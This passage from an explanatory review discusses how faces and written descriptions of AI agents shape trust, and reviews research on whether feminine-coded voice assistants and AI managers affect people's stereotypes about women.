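Written claims influenced them more. The capable-sounding description in the text experiment raised their ratings on all six scales, with effects from .010 for trust to .022 for leadership. The description was no more informative than a face, because the "strong" manager also chose at random. A company that drops the face but advertises its system as a confident problem-solver can therefore still win unearned trust from people it has disappointed.

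Showing people evidence of an agent's accuracy addresses the effect more directly than redesigning its face. In Rezlescu and colleagues' trust game, showing people their partner's record removed most of the advantage of a trustworthy-looking face. People need such a record to tell a good system from a bad one, whatever it looks like.

### Effects on how people see women

The other concern is about people who may never use the system. Users who get used to giving orders to feminine assistants, or to insulting them, might come to expect the same compliance from women. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* traces much of this debate to 2017, when journalists found that Siri, Alexa and similar assistants gave coy or submissive replies to insults and sexual requests. UNESCO titled a 2019 report "I'd blush if I could", after one of Siri's replies.

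Live Science's *'The problem isn't just Siri or Alexa'* cites a 2023 experiment in which 18% of interactions with a female-embodied agent focused on sex, compared with 10% for a male one. This doesn't show that the behaviour spreads to human relationships. The same people might already have behaved that way towards women, or might do so only with agents.

Testing for spillover requires measuring people's views of women after they have used the agent. ADAPT Centre's *The Impact of Virtual Assistant (VA) Use on Stereotypical Gender Views*, a notice for a talk by Madeleine Steeds, a researcher at University College Dublin, describes the worry about having a female-coded voice at home that carries out simple tasks on command. Steeds and colleagues (2025) then investigated whether gendered voice agents affect people's stereotypes. Han and colleagues cite that work only for the claim that people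 apply gendered expectations to AI from minimal cues, which is an earlier step in the argument.

Other studies conflict on whether giving technology a gender reinforces stereotypes. Ashley Martin and Malia Mason found that it reinforced harmful stereotypes and also made people more attached to the technology, as reported in *New psychology research finds people feel more attached to gendered technology* (Staloch, 2022). That attachment gives companies a commercial reason to keep the gender despite the stereotyping. However, in a simulated travel-planning task with 202 people, neither the gender of a voice agent nor how much it flattered them changed how strongly they endorsed gender stereotypes.

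One short task is a weak test of how years of daily use might affect people. Brief contact can sometimes change people's views, as it did when the female virtual character in Armando and colleagues' review talked to women about engineering. But that character described women's achievements, which isn't part of a travel assistant's job.

Most of this research concerns assistants that take orders, usually through a voice. An AI manager with a feminine face makes judgements, so the usual argument about submissiveness doesn't apply. Regular contact with one might make female authority seem more ordinary, or it might lead people to associate a woman's face with automated decisions they resent. Researchers could test this by measuring participants' views of human female managers before and after several weeks of decisions from such a system.
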